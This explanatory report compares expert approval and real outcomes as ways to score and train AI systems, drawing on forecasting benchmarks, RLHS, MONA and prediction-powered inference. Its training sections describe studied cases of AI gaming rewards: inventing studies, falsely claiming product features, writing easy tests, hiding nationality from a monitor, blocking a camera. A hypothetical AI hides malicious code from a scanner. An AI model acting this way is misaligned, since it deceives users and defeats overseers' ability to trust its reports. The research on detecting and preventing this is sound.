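Metaculus compares the two teams with a *head-to-head score*, which is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave the actual outcome. The last column below converts the average score into the probability the bots would have given that outcome if the professionals had given it 70 percent.

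| Season | Professionals' lead, in points | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 69.8% |

Wilson published the summer results in December 2026, with a p-value of 0.935. That implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the professionals. The improvement since 2025 is much larger than that margin. In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals led "by a large margin", but this was no longer true of the spring season.

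These figures compare teams of ten. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

### Skill scores

An evaluator who wants to know what a forecaster adds can start by comparing its score with that of a baseline. The *Brier skill score* is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes:

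$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The result depends heavily on the baseline. The "baseline score" in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, for instance, uses a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability, which is 50 percent for a yes-or-no question. Here are the two forecasters from the opening example:

| | Brier score | Skill against 50% | Skill against the market |
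|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the price (80%) | 0.1300 | 48% | 0% |
| Gives the true chance (85%) | 0.1275 | 49% | 1.9% |

Against a baseline of 50 percent, both look highly skilled. The market baseline shows that one of them has contributed nothing.

Some human experts seem to improve on a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 races on the day before the election. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket had 0.101, which gives the superforecasters a skill score of about 15 percent relative to the market. These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. Iowa accounts for about two-fifths of the gap, because the superforecasters gave the Democratic winner a 52 percent chance and the market gave 43. The superforecasters were also more confident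 than the market about the Democratic winners in Ohio and Michigan. Forecast errors in Senate races tend to go in the same direction, so this is much weaker evidence than 16 independent successes would be.

With an expert baseline, an evaluator can see who beat the experts, but the ranking doesn't change. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, proves this for the simple difference between a forecaster's Brier score and the market's. If everyone answers the same questions, the evaluator subtracts the same number from every score, so a system that copies the price well still ranks high.

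### Information beyond the price

A forecaster with a poor Brier score can still know something valuable. Suppose a market prices 200 events at 80 percent each, but half have a 90 percent chance and half have a 70 percent chance. One forecaster copies the price. Another can tell the two kinds apart but is far too cautious, and says 60 percent for the more likely events and 40 percent for the others.

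| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price, copied | 0.16 |
| Cautious forecaster | 0.24 |
| Cautious forecaster's answers plus 30 points | 0.15 |

The copier ranks well ahead of the cautious forecaster, but someone who already has the market price learns nothing from the copier. That person could correct the cautious forecaster's answers and use them to make better forecasts than the market's.

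To measure this kind of contribution, an evaluator can fit one model that predicts outcomes from the price $m$ alone and another that uses both the price and the forecast $f$. The gain is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

$$\Delta LL = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln P(y_i \mid m_i, f_i) - \ln P(y_i \mid m_i)\right]$$

In the example, the cautious forecaster's gain is 0.032 and the copier's is zero. With real data, even a useless forecast will appear to help a little, because the larger model can fit accidental patterns. The evaluator therefore has to subtract the gain expected by chance.

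Vaticinus Research applied this measure to 370,972 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds. After the correction, leading language models added about 0.001 to the market price, and newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09 in the one round with human forecasts, but that round had 23 people and 56 questions, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The model figure comes from the benchmark's standard runs of general-purpose models, and systems that did their own research seemed to add somewhat more. The model figure therefore doesn't contradict the results for Cassi.

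The same question arises in medicine and other fields that have no market price. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test of whether experts' predictions contain information about the outcome that the recorded inputs don't. If $X$ is the record, $\hat{Y}$ the expert's prediction and $Y$ the outcome, the test looks for evidence against

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

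which means that, among cases with the same record, the expert's prediction says nothing more about the outcome.

The evaluator finds pairs of cases with identical or nearly identical records, then repeatedly swaps the expert's two predictions within randomly chosen pairs. If the expert knows nothing beyond the record, the swapped predictions should be about as accurate as the real ones. Suppose a doctor admits one patient and sends home another with the same record, and only one of them turns out to need treatment. In 20 such pairs, a doctor with no additional information would admit the right patient about ten times, and would have about a 2 percent chance of doing so at least 15 times.

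The researchers tried the test on emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They found that the doctors were using information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. A hospital that compared only accuracy might have replaced the doctors with the score and lost that information.

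An evaluator can also reverse the test by adding the experts' predictions to $X$ and checking whether the AI adds anything more. A copier would fail, but so could an AI with useful information if there were too few matched pairs. If the paired cases are only roughly alike, the AI may appear to add something because of recorded differences between them.

### When copying is good enough

Someone who only needs a good probability may not care where it came from. A company deciding whether to protect itself against rising interest rates can use a copied forecast of 80 percent just as well as an original one. Copying may even be the best policy, since ForecastBench's test models did worse when they departed from the price. On this view, a system that finds and repeats the best available forecast does what is needed, and the ordinary Brier score is the right measure.

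The company should still not pay much for a forecast that it could look up for free. A copied forecast also repeats any mistakes the crowd makes. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

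The argument fails where no crowd exists. There is no market on whether a particular supplier will deliver a part by March, so a good score earned by copying is no evidence that an AI could answer that question. The test models that scored 68.1 with the price scored 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50 percent every time. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. He considers AI forecasters at least as good as the best humans on traditional questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far this extends to other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

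AI systems can forecast some things well without a crowd to copy. ForecastBench's dataset questions have no market price, and in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute counted 17 AI submissions ahead of the superforecasters in its preliminary ranking on these questions. But the dataset questions come with a current value and usually a long history of similar data, which the question about the supplier may lack. To test whether an AI can answer questions like the one about the supplier, an evaluator would have to write some that no market covers and wait for the outcomes.

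## What systems learn when trained on each score

Developers also use these scores to train AI systems, and a flaw that hardly affects a measurement can ruin a system trained on it. Suppose an AI writes 100 answers to a medical question. Experts rate 99 of them correctly, at an average of 6 out of 10. The other answer cites a convincing study that doesn't exist, and the experts give it a 9, though it deserves a 2. The average rating is 6.03 when it should be 5.96, which is close enough for most purposes. But a developer who trains the AI to write more answers like the highest-rated one will get a system that invents studies. Its average rating will rise to 9 while the quality of its answers falls to 2.

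The usual training method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries many answers, each gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward can come from experts' approval or from outcomes. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

### Approval before the consequences are known

An AI trained on experts' approval learns their shared mistakes, because it loses reward whenever it points out something they all overlook. It also learns to be conventional, because an unusual treatment plan earns nothing extra unless the experts can see why it is better. And it learns to write answers that look good when the experts judge them.

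Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the last of these problems in *RLHS*. They argue that people who rate advice are partly predicting how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort their prediction. To test this, they trained small language models as shopping assistants. Each customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could choose one of three products or buy nothing. The assistant could see the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them.

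A larger language model played the customers and picked the better conversation from each pair. In one version of the training, it chose without information about how the purchase would turn out. In the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution.

The researchers measured both the customers' satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and how useful the assistant had really been. Usefulness was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,500 when a suitable television cost $1,000 would score 0.67. The table shows the results for one of the models:

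| When customers gave feedback | Satisfaction | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied. But since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71 percent of them must have bought something unsuitable and would have done better buying nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

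The researchers then tested two versions of another model on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The people could not tell which assistant was better until they learned what they had bought. But the purchases were imaginary, and the researchers had assigned the requirements. It is also much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution than what a drug will do to a patient over ten years.

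Liang and colleagues reply that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. It doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. The last row of the first table supports their claim about accuracy, since even a small model's simulations made the assistant useful.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Experts can also be too optimistic about work in their own field. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers received their ideas at random within topics they knew, spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Expert reviewers then scored the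 projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares these scores with those that experts had given the ideas alone, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

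Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead on all four, but with only 43 projects, the final differences were not statistically significant. The first ratings were also of little use for identifying the best ideas within each group, since the correlation between first and final overall scores was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones.

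One reason is that experts who saw only the idea often assumed it would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." The AI also tended to propose impressive but expensive studies, such as recruiting native speakers of many languages to judge a model's answers. In six projects, the researchers replaced human judges with automatic tests, but excluding these projects did not change the main result.

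The final scores are still expert opinions, although the reviewers could now see experimental results. Si and colleagues didn't train an AI on the ratings. If a developer had, the AI ideas would have earned more reward than the human experts' ideas, even though they turned out no better.

### Training forecasters on what happened

Forecasting suits training on outcomes because the answer eventually becomes clear and the forecaster usually can't affect it. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model on about 110,000 questions, 10,000 of them from Polymarket. The reward was the Brier score with its sign reversed. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven runs had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the model before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market price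 scored 0.151.

In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained a model that also learned to search for its own evidence. They hid market prices so that it couldn't copy them. They emphasize that the model narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 test questions, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256. But answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.250, and the market scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers had excluded those on which the market was nearly certain, but the result is still weak evidence of forecasting skill.

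Training brought the model's stated probabilities closer to how often the events happened, reducing the average gap from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also went from answering 79 percent of questions to nearly all of them, which is unsurprising, since not answering earned a lower reward than saying 50 percent.

### When a good scoring rule teaches the wrong lesson

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but a training method can remove that incentive. In a common method called GRPO, the AI makes several forecasts for the same question, and training favors those that score better than the group's average. The standard version also divides each forecast's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group.

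Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance, and the AI makes two forecasts, 70 and 90 percent. They are equally far from the truth, so neither should have an advantage. If the event happens, the higher forecast has the better Brier score by 0.08 (0.01 against 0.09). If it doesn't, the higher forecast is worse by 0.32 (0.81 against 0.49). These balance on average:

$$0.8 \times 0.08 = 0.2 \times 0.32 = 0.064$$

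With only two forecasts, dividing the difference by the spread makes every win or loss the same size. The higher forecast wins 80 percent of the time, so training pushes the AI toward 90 percent and then toward certainty.

Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With the division, 39.3 percent of one model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, only 7.9 percent were in those tenths. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that the division can also distort the probabilities in other ways when a question has several possible answers. In their experiments, it made the probabilities worse but hardly affected how often the AI's top answer was right, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

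Outcome rewards also don't depend on how the AI reaches its answer. After Turtel and colleagues removed the division, some of the model's written reasoning switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. The researchers added penalties for nonsense and for missing explanations, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, found another unwanted lesson when they asked open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The AI gave a name and its confidence $q$ that the name was right. A version of the Brier score gave it $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. If the best guess has a probability $c$ of being right and the AI honestly reports $q = c$, its expected reward is

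$$c\,[1-(1-c)^2] - (1-c)\,c^2 = c^2$$

For a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right, the expected reward is only 0.0025, barely more than the zero the model would get for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. The trained model answered "Unknown" about 40 percent of the time. When the researchers added one point for every right answer, the expected reward for the same guess rose to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence $q$, so it gave the model no reason to exaggerate. When the researchers rewarded only right answers, the model did learn to exaggerate its confidence, and it scored worse than if it had always reported zero confidence.

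### Late results and many earlier choices

Training on outcomes is slow if the developer has to wait for them. To avoid the wait, Chandak and colleagues wrote roughly 52,000 questions from old news articles. This brought back the problem of label leakage, because more than 40 percent of the questions they had selected contained the answer. They had to rewrite or discard these. A model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

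An outcome also gives little information about which earlier choices were good. Suppose an AI makes 30 searches over three months and then correctly forecasts an election. The result doesn't show which searches helped, or whether the AI was lucky. Ye and colleagues reduced the problem by asking for forecasts of the same event on several dates and scoring each one separately, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks.

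Their model's Brier score on one set of new questions improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771. These scores are much higher than those for yes-or-no questions because they add up the errors for every possible answer. Training on several dates worked better than training on one. But in the version that kept notes between dates, training did not reward a note written in March for improving the April forecast, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

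### High rewards by unwanted routes

The risks are greater when an AI can affect the outcome or how it is recorded. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns an AI's research ideas into code, runs the experiments and measures the results. One task was to train a small language model to predict text better. Several times during development, the AI changed the model in a way that gave it access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers then locked the test settings and made the model predict one word at a time.

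Even without cheating, training on the results favored safe ideas. An idea whose code failed to run earned no reward, and more complex ideas seemed to fail more often. By the end of training, 119 of every 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. One excellent idea is usually more useful to a researcher than many safe ones, but training raised the average reward without improving the best idea in each round.

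Using outcomes to select ideas worked better. When Si and colleagues showed other AI models the results of earlier ideas and asked for improvements, one model found a way to train a small language model to 69.4 percent accuracy on math problems. The starting method reached 48.0 percent, and the best student in a Stanford course reached 68.8. The lead over the student is too small to mean much, because the search picked the method for its high score on the same problems. On the text prediction task, the best AI solution reached the target in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the starting method and 2.1 for the human record.

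### Replacing the later reward with a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to stop an AI from learning reward hacks that take several steps, even if nobody notices them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the action at step $i$ to increase all the rewards from then on. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) counts only the immediate reward $r_i$ and an overseer's forecast $a_i$ of how useful the action will be later:

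$$\text{Ordinary: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + a_i$$

In the first of three experiments, an AI wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Its first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, not how thorough they were, and its second on whether the program passed them. Suppose correct tests earn 1 point, and the program would pass 100 percent of easy tests but only 60 percent of thorough ones. Ordinary training gives easy tests a total of 2 points and thorough ones 1.6, so the AI learns to write easy tests. With MONA, writing either kind earns 1 point, so training doesn't favor the easy ones.

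The AI with ordinary training learned to write easy tests. It earned more reward than the MONA version, but its programs did worse on thorough tests the researchers had kept back.

In the second experiment, the AI summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The AI with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. The MONA version ignored nationality and did about as well as possible without it.

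In the third experiment, a simple game, the AI was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the block going in. With ordinary training, the AI used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both blocks into the hole, earning the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in only one block.

MONA earned less reward in all three experiments, but the reward it missed came from things the designers didn't want. It did worse at the intended task when the researchers made the overseer's forecasts in the game less accurate. When the forecasts were very inaccurate, the AI had to take more of the later rewards into account to finish the task.

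These experiments show that MONA can work, but not how often the problem arises in practice, because the researchers designed the tasks to reward cheating. They also told the programming AI to be a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it.

### Two opposite remedies

Liang and colleagues show raters the consequences before asking for approval, while Farquhar and colleagues say the overseer must not see them. The two studies address different weaknesses. The shopping assistant got its reward by misleading the person making the forecast, whereas the loan AI did so by influencing a later decision, and its summaries looked harmless to the monitor.

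Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on consequences. They had a frozen copy of the AI make the loan decision from each summary and used that decision as the summary's approval. The AI again began hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. The researchers concede that MONA can't prevent a reward hack that takes only one step, such as telling people what they want to hear. For such hacks, they recommend better oversight rather than feedback given in hindsight.

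### Can an approved system surpass its overseer?

The main objection to approval is that it limits an AI to what the overseer can recognize as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players mistook for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues admit that an AI trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move.

They reply that recognizing a good plan is easier than making one. They prove that if the overseer can accurately forecast how well an expert would do after each possible action, an AI that perfectly maximizes the MONA reward will do at least as well as the expert. For example, suppose a doctor habitually prescribes drug A but can correctly forecast that, under her later care, 60 percent of patients would recover with A and 70 percent with B. An AI rewarded on her forecasts would choose B and do better than she does. But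 if she wrongly expected only 50 percent to recover with B, the AI would choose A, as she does.

Supporters of outcome rewards can answer that a surprising strategy is welcome when the measure is right. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good one. An election forecaster can't change who wins, so requiring experts to approve each forecast would add the experts' errors and prevent little harm. Developers can fix a measure that an AI can exploit, as Si and colleagues did when they locked their test settings.

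That answer is weaker when the measure is only a proxy, such as rearrest or medical costs. Fixing the measure also works only if someone notices the problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI trained to make money that learns to send malicious emails. A scanner detects the emails, and the developers add a penalty for any that are detected. The AI might then learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it.

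Their loan experiment is only partial evidence for this danger. The AI hid nationality from a monitor, but it also hid it when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality, so the penalty may not have caused the concealment. The researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the AI systems of January 2025 and recommended closer monitoring first. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so that advice is less reassuring now.

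## Using expert judgments and outcomes together

An evaluator or developer can also combine expert judgments with outcomes. Expert judgment may be the better guide for some cases and outcomes for others, and a few outcomes can show how far off the experts' grades are. Any combination depends on an assumption about when the experts are right.

### Experts where they are consistent, outcomes elsewhere

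Call workers at the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports the county should investigate. The county's risk model predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home, but workers worry about much more than removal. A badly neglected child may stay at home because the family accepts help, and a model trained on removals will score such reports as low risk.

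In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2021) propose treating the workers' decision as the correct answer where workers are consistent with one another, and using the outcome elsewhere. Consistency is hard to measure here because only one worker decides on each report.

The researchers start by training a model to predict the worker's decision from the record. A predicted 98 percent chance of investigation means that workers almost always investigated similar reports. But those decisions may reflect one worker's habits. Suppose the data contain 200 reports about infants with a parent in jail, all of which were investigated. If 20 workers handled ten each, they seem to agree, but if one worker handled all 200, nobody knows what the others would have done.

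To tell these situations apart, the researchers use *influence functions*, which estimate how a prediction would change if a particular past decision counted slightly more in training. Adding up the influence of each worker's decisions shows whether the prediction depends on many workers or a few, and whether they push it in the same direction. If $A$ is the set of cases that pass this check, $D$ the worker's decision and $Y$ the recorded outcome, the new label is

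$$\tilde{Y} = \begin{cases} D & \text{if the case is in } A \\ Y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers call this *label amalgamation*. When workers would consistently investigate a report, its label is positive even if nobody removed the child.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, their earlier paper, proposed a more cautious method. It used the workers' decisions only for reports they consistently chose not to investigate, where nobody sees the outcome. The method did not change overall performance on the hotline data, probably because few decisions against investigating were predictable enough for it to use.

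De-Arteaga and colleagues tested label amalgamation on the hotline's records. They found high-risk cases that workers recognized but removals did not fully capture, and the merged labels helped the model catch more of them. The version published in *Management Science* reports that models trained on both outcomes and expert decisions predicted better than models trained on either alone, both on child-welfare data and in simulations of a clinical setting.

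If the merged labels are also the reference standard, part of the score is agreement with the experts, and a model trained on such labels has a built-in advantage. A fairer test would use an outcome that was not used to make the labels, such as later hospital admissions for injuries.

The main condition, which the researchers state, is that consistency must indicate correctness. If every call worker mistakes poverty for neglect, their judgments of poor families will be consistent but often wrong. Outcomes might have exposed the mistake, but the method ignores outcomes in these cases, so the model learns it too.

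Sometimes no outcome is available to check this condition. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studied predictions of recovery for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. One of the study's labeling rules gave these patients a label only if three experts all put the chance of recovery at 1 percent or less. The paper calls the assumption that consistent experts are correct "unverifiable". Models trained under ten labeling rules had average scores between 0.921 and 0.927, so the scores were little help in choosing a rule.

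*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses observed outcomes where they are reliable and experts' estimates of recovery where they aren't. It keeps the two separate and doesn't treat the estimates as ground truth. Reporting separate scores for outcomes and expert judgments seems wise for label amalgamation too, since readers could then see how much of a result is agreement with experts.

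### Correcting many grades with a few outcomes

Suppose experts have graded 10,000 of an AI's decisions and approved 88 percent. The evaluator can follow up only 500, chosen at random. The experts had approved 90 percent of those, but only 81 percent turned out well. Approval exceeded success by 9 points in the sample, so the evaluator subtracts 9 points from 88 and estimates a success rate of 79 percent for all 10,000.

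Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements, but the arithmetic is the same for experts' grades. Let $f$ be the grade (1 for approval, 0 otherwise), $Y$ the outcome (1 if the decision turned out well), $N$ the number of graded cases and $n$ the number followed up. The estimate is

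$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - f_j)$$

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. It uses the grades without assuming they are accurate, because the second term removes their average error.

The evaluator could also ignore the grades and report the 81 percent. The choice depends on the margins of error, which at the usual 95 percent level are

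$$\text{With grades: } 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{Outcomes alone: } 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_Y}{n}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. When $N$ is large, the grades help if the difference between outcome and grade varies less from case to case than the outcome itself does. Experts who are too generous by a constant amount do no harm, but experts who are wrong unpredictably do.

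The figures in the example don't show how often the experts were wrong about individual cases. The table compares two possibilities that both fit:

| | Grades wrong in 65 of the 500 | Grades wrong in 115 of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes alone | 81% ± 3.4 | 81% ± 3.4 |
| With grades | 79% ± 3.1 | 79% ± 4.2 |
| With weighted grades | 79.7% ± 3.0 | 80.8% ± 3.4 |

In the right-hand column, the experts' grades make the estimate less precise than it would be without them. With about 78 wrong grades, the precision would be the same either way.

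The last row uses a remedy from *PPI++* (2023), which multiplies the adjustment by a weight $\lambda$ estimated from the data:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j\right)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and 0 ignores the grades. Here the best weights are about 0.65 and 0.12.

Even with the best weight, expert grades often reduce the number of outcomes needed only slightly. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number falls by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. Halving it would therefore require a correlation of about 0.7 between grades and outcomes. The judgments of Goldberg's psychologists had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, which would reduce the number by about 8 percent.

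An evaluator can do better by spending the budget selectively. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a method for choosing which predictors to consult and which cases to check. Across 47 test scenarios, the method's confidence intervals were about 20 percent narrower on average than those from the checked cases alone. Matching that precision without predictors would take about 56 percent more checked cases. Consulting the most accurate predictor about every case was not always best.

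AI developers can also use the method with expert ratings as the trusted measurement. In an example from *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), an automatic rater scores many of a model's answers and a human expert scores a few. The method then estimates how the expert would score all the answers, so any errors in the expert's scoring carry over to the estimate.

### Why the followed cases must be random

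The correction works because the experts' average error in the 500 should be close to their average error in the 10,000. Suppose the evaluator instead uses 500 patients who came back to the clinic on their own. Patients who recovered had little reason to return, so perhaps only 60 percent of these cases turned out well, although the experts had approved 90 percent. The estimate would then be 88 + (60 − 90), or 58 percent, and the margin of error would not account for the bias in who returned.

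The sample can overrepresent some kinds of cases if the evaluator knows each case's chance of selection and weights the case accordingly. Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend the method to some situations where the two groups of cases differ in known ways. Neither option helps if most of the patients in a random sample don't answer the phone. The method also can't recover outcomes that the decision makes impossible to observe. For example, a random sample of defendants will include some who are in jail, and the evaluator can't observe what they would have done if released.

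The experts must grade the 500 without knowing how they turned out. Otherwise outcome bias will pull those grades toward the results, and the correction will be too small for the other 9,500.

The method also reduces the amount of follow-up but not the wait, so if outcomes take two years, the correction does too. An evaluator who can't wait could subtract the 9-point gap found in an older set of decisions from this year's approval rate, but only if the gap has stayed the same. It has probably grown if the developer has since trained the AI on experts' approval.

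### The goal, the record and the judgment

A corrected estimate is only as good as the outcome used to correct it. If "turned out well" means that police made no arrest, correcting the experts' grades with 500 outcomes will move those grades toward arrest records. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends working out how the goal, the recorded proxy and the decision affect one another before relying on a score.

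They draw these relationships as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The goal, $Y^*$, is something nobody observes directly, such as whether a person reoffends. The proxy, $Y$, is what the records contain. Other parts of the diagram are the decision, the information available to the AI, and information that only people have. From the diagram, the researchers identify five problems, shown here with examples from pretrial release:

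| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police never arrest some people who commit crimes |
| Intervention effects | Supervision prevents an offense that would otherwise have happened |
| Selective labels | Nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released |
| Selection bias | Judges seldom release one group, so the outcome data contain few of its members |
| Confounding | A judge's decision depends on something unrecorded that also affects reoffending |

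When a decision has no effect on the outcome, as when an AI estimates the sale price of a house in past records, measurement error is the only one of the five problems that can arise. In some tasks, an evaluator can therefore rule out the other four by first checking whether the decision changes the outcome. Researchers often skip this step. In 66 of the 72 experiments on AI-assisted decisions that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed, researchers treated the proxy as the goal, gave people and the AI the same information, and assumed that decisions didn't affect outcomes.

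The researchers also separate *measurement*, the choice of a label to represent the goal, from *prediction* of that label. Testing a model on new cases checks only the prediction. The health-cost tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs well, but costs were a poor measure of need. Label amalgamation is also a choice of measurement, so it needs evidence beyond the model's accuracy.

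*Outcome cross-validation* tests a model trained on one proxy against others. If a model trained to predict which children will be removed from their homes also identifies children who later go to the hospital with injuries, removal is a more believable proxy for harm. In the *Oracle Test*, a thought experiment, evaluators imagine that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. A perfect predictor of arrests would still miss offenders whom police never arrest.

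Evaluators can also treat an expert's judgment and a recorded outcome as two imperfect measures of the same goal. Guerdan and colleagues point to methods from psychology and medical statistics that estimate the accuracy of several measures without a perfect one to compare them with. In a simple version, an expert, a recorded outcome and an AI each answer yes or no. Each is equally likely to be wrong whether the true answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent. If $p_E$ is the expert's accuracy and $a_{EY}$, $a_{EM}$ and $a_{YM}$ are the agreement rates between expert and outcome, expert and AI, and outcome and AI, then

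$$(2p_E-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{EY}-1)(2a_{EM}-1)}{2a_{YM}-1}$$

Suppose the expert agrees with the recorded outcome in 74 percent of cases and with the AI in 71 percent, and the AI agrees with the outcome in 78 percent. Then the expert must be right 80 percent of the time, the AI 85 percent, and the recorded outcome 90 percent.

The formula can mislead if its assumption of independence is false. Suppose the three accuracies are unchanged, but the AI learned from expert labels and copies many of the expert's mistakes, so the two agree in 90 percent of cases. The formula now puts the expert's accuracy at 91 percent and the AI's at 98 percent, because it counts agreement that comes from shared errors as evidence that both are right.

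### A plan for a cancer-screening AI

Suppose a breast screening service wants to replace its second human reader with an AI. It randomly assigns 50,000 women to the new system and 50,000 to two human readers. The goal is to prevent deaths and serious illness from breast cancer without treating women for tumors that would never have harmed them.

The number of cancers found at screening is available within months, but it is flawed as a main score. The Oracle Test shows that even an AI that perfectly predicted which scans would lead the service's current readers to a confirmed cancer would miss every interval cancer and flag every harmless tumor that the readers find.

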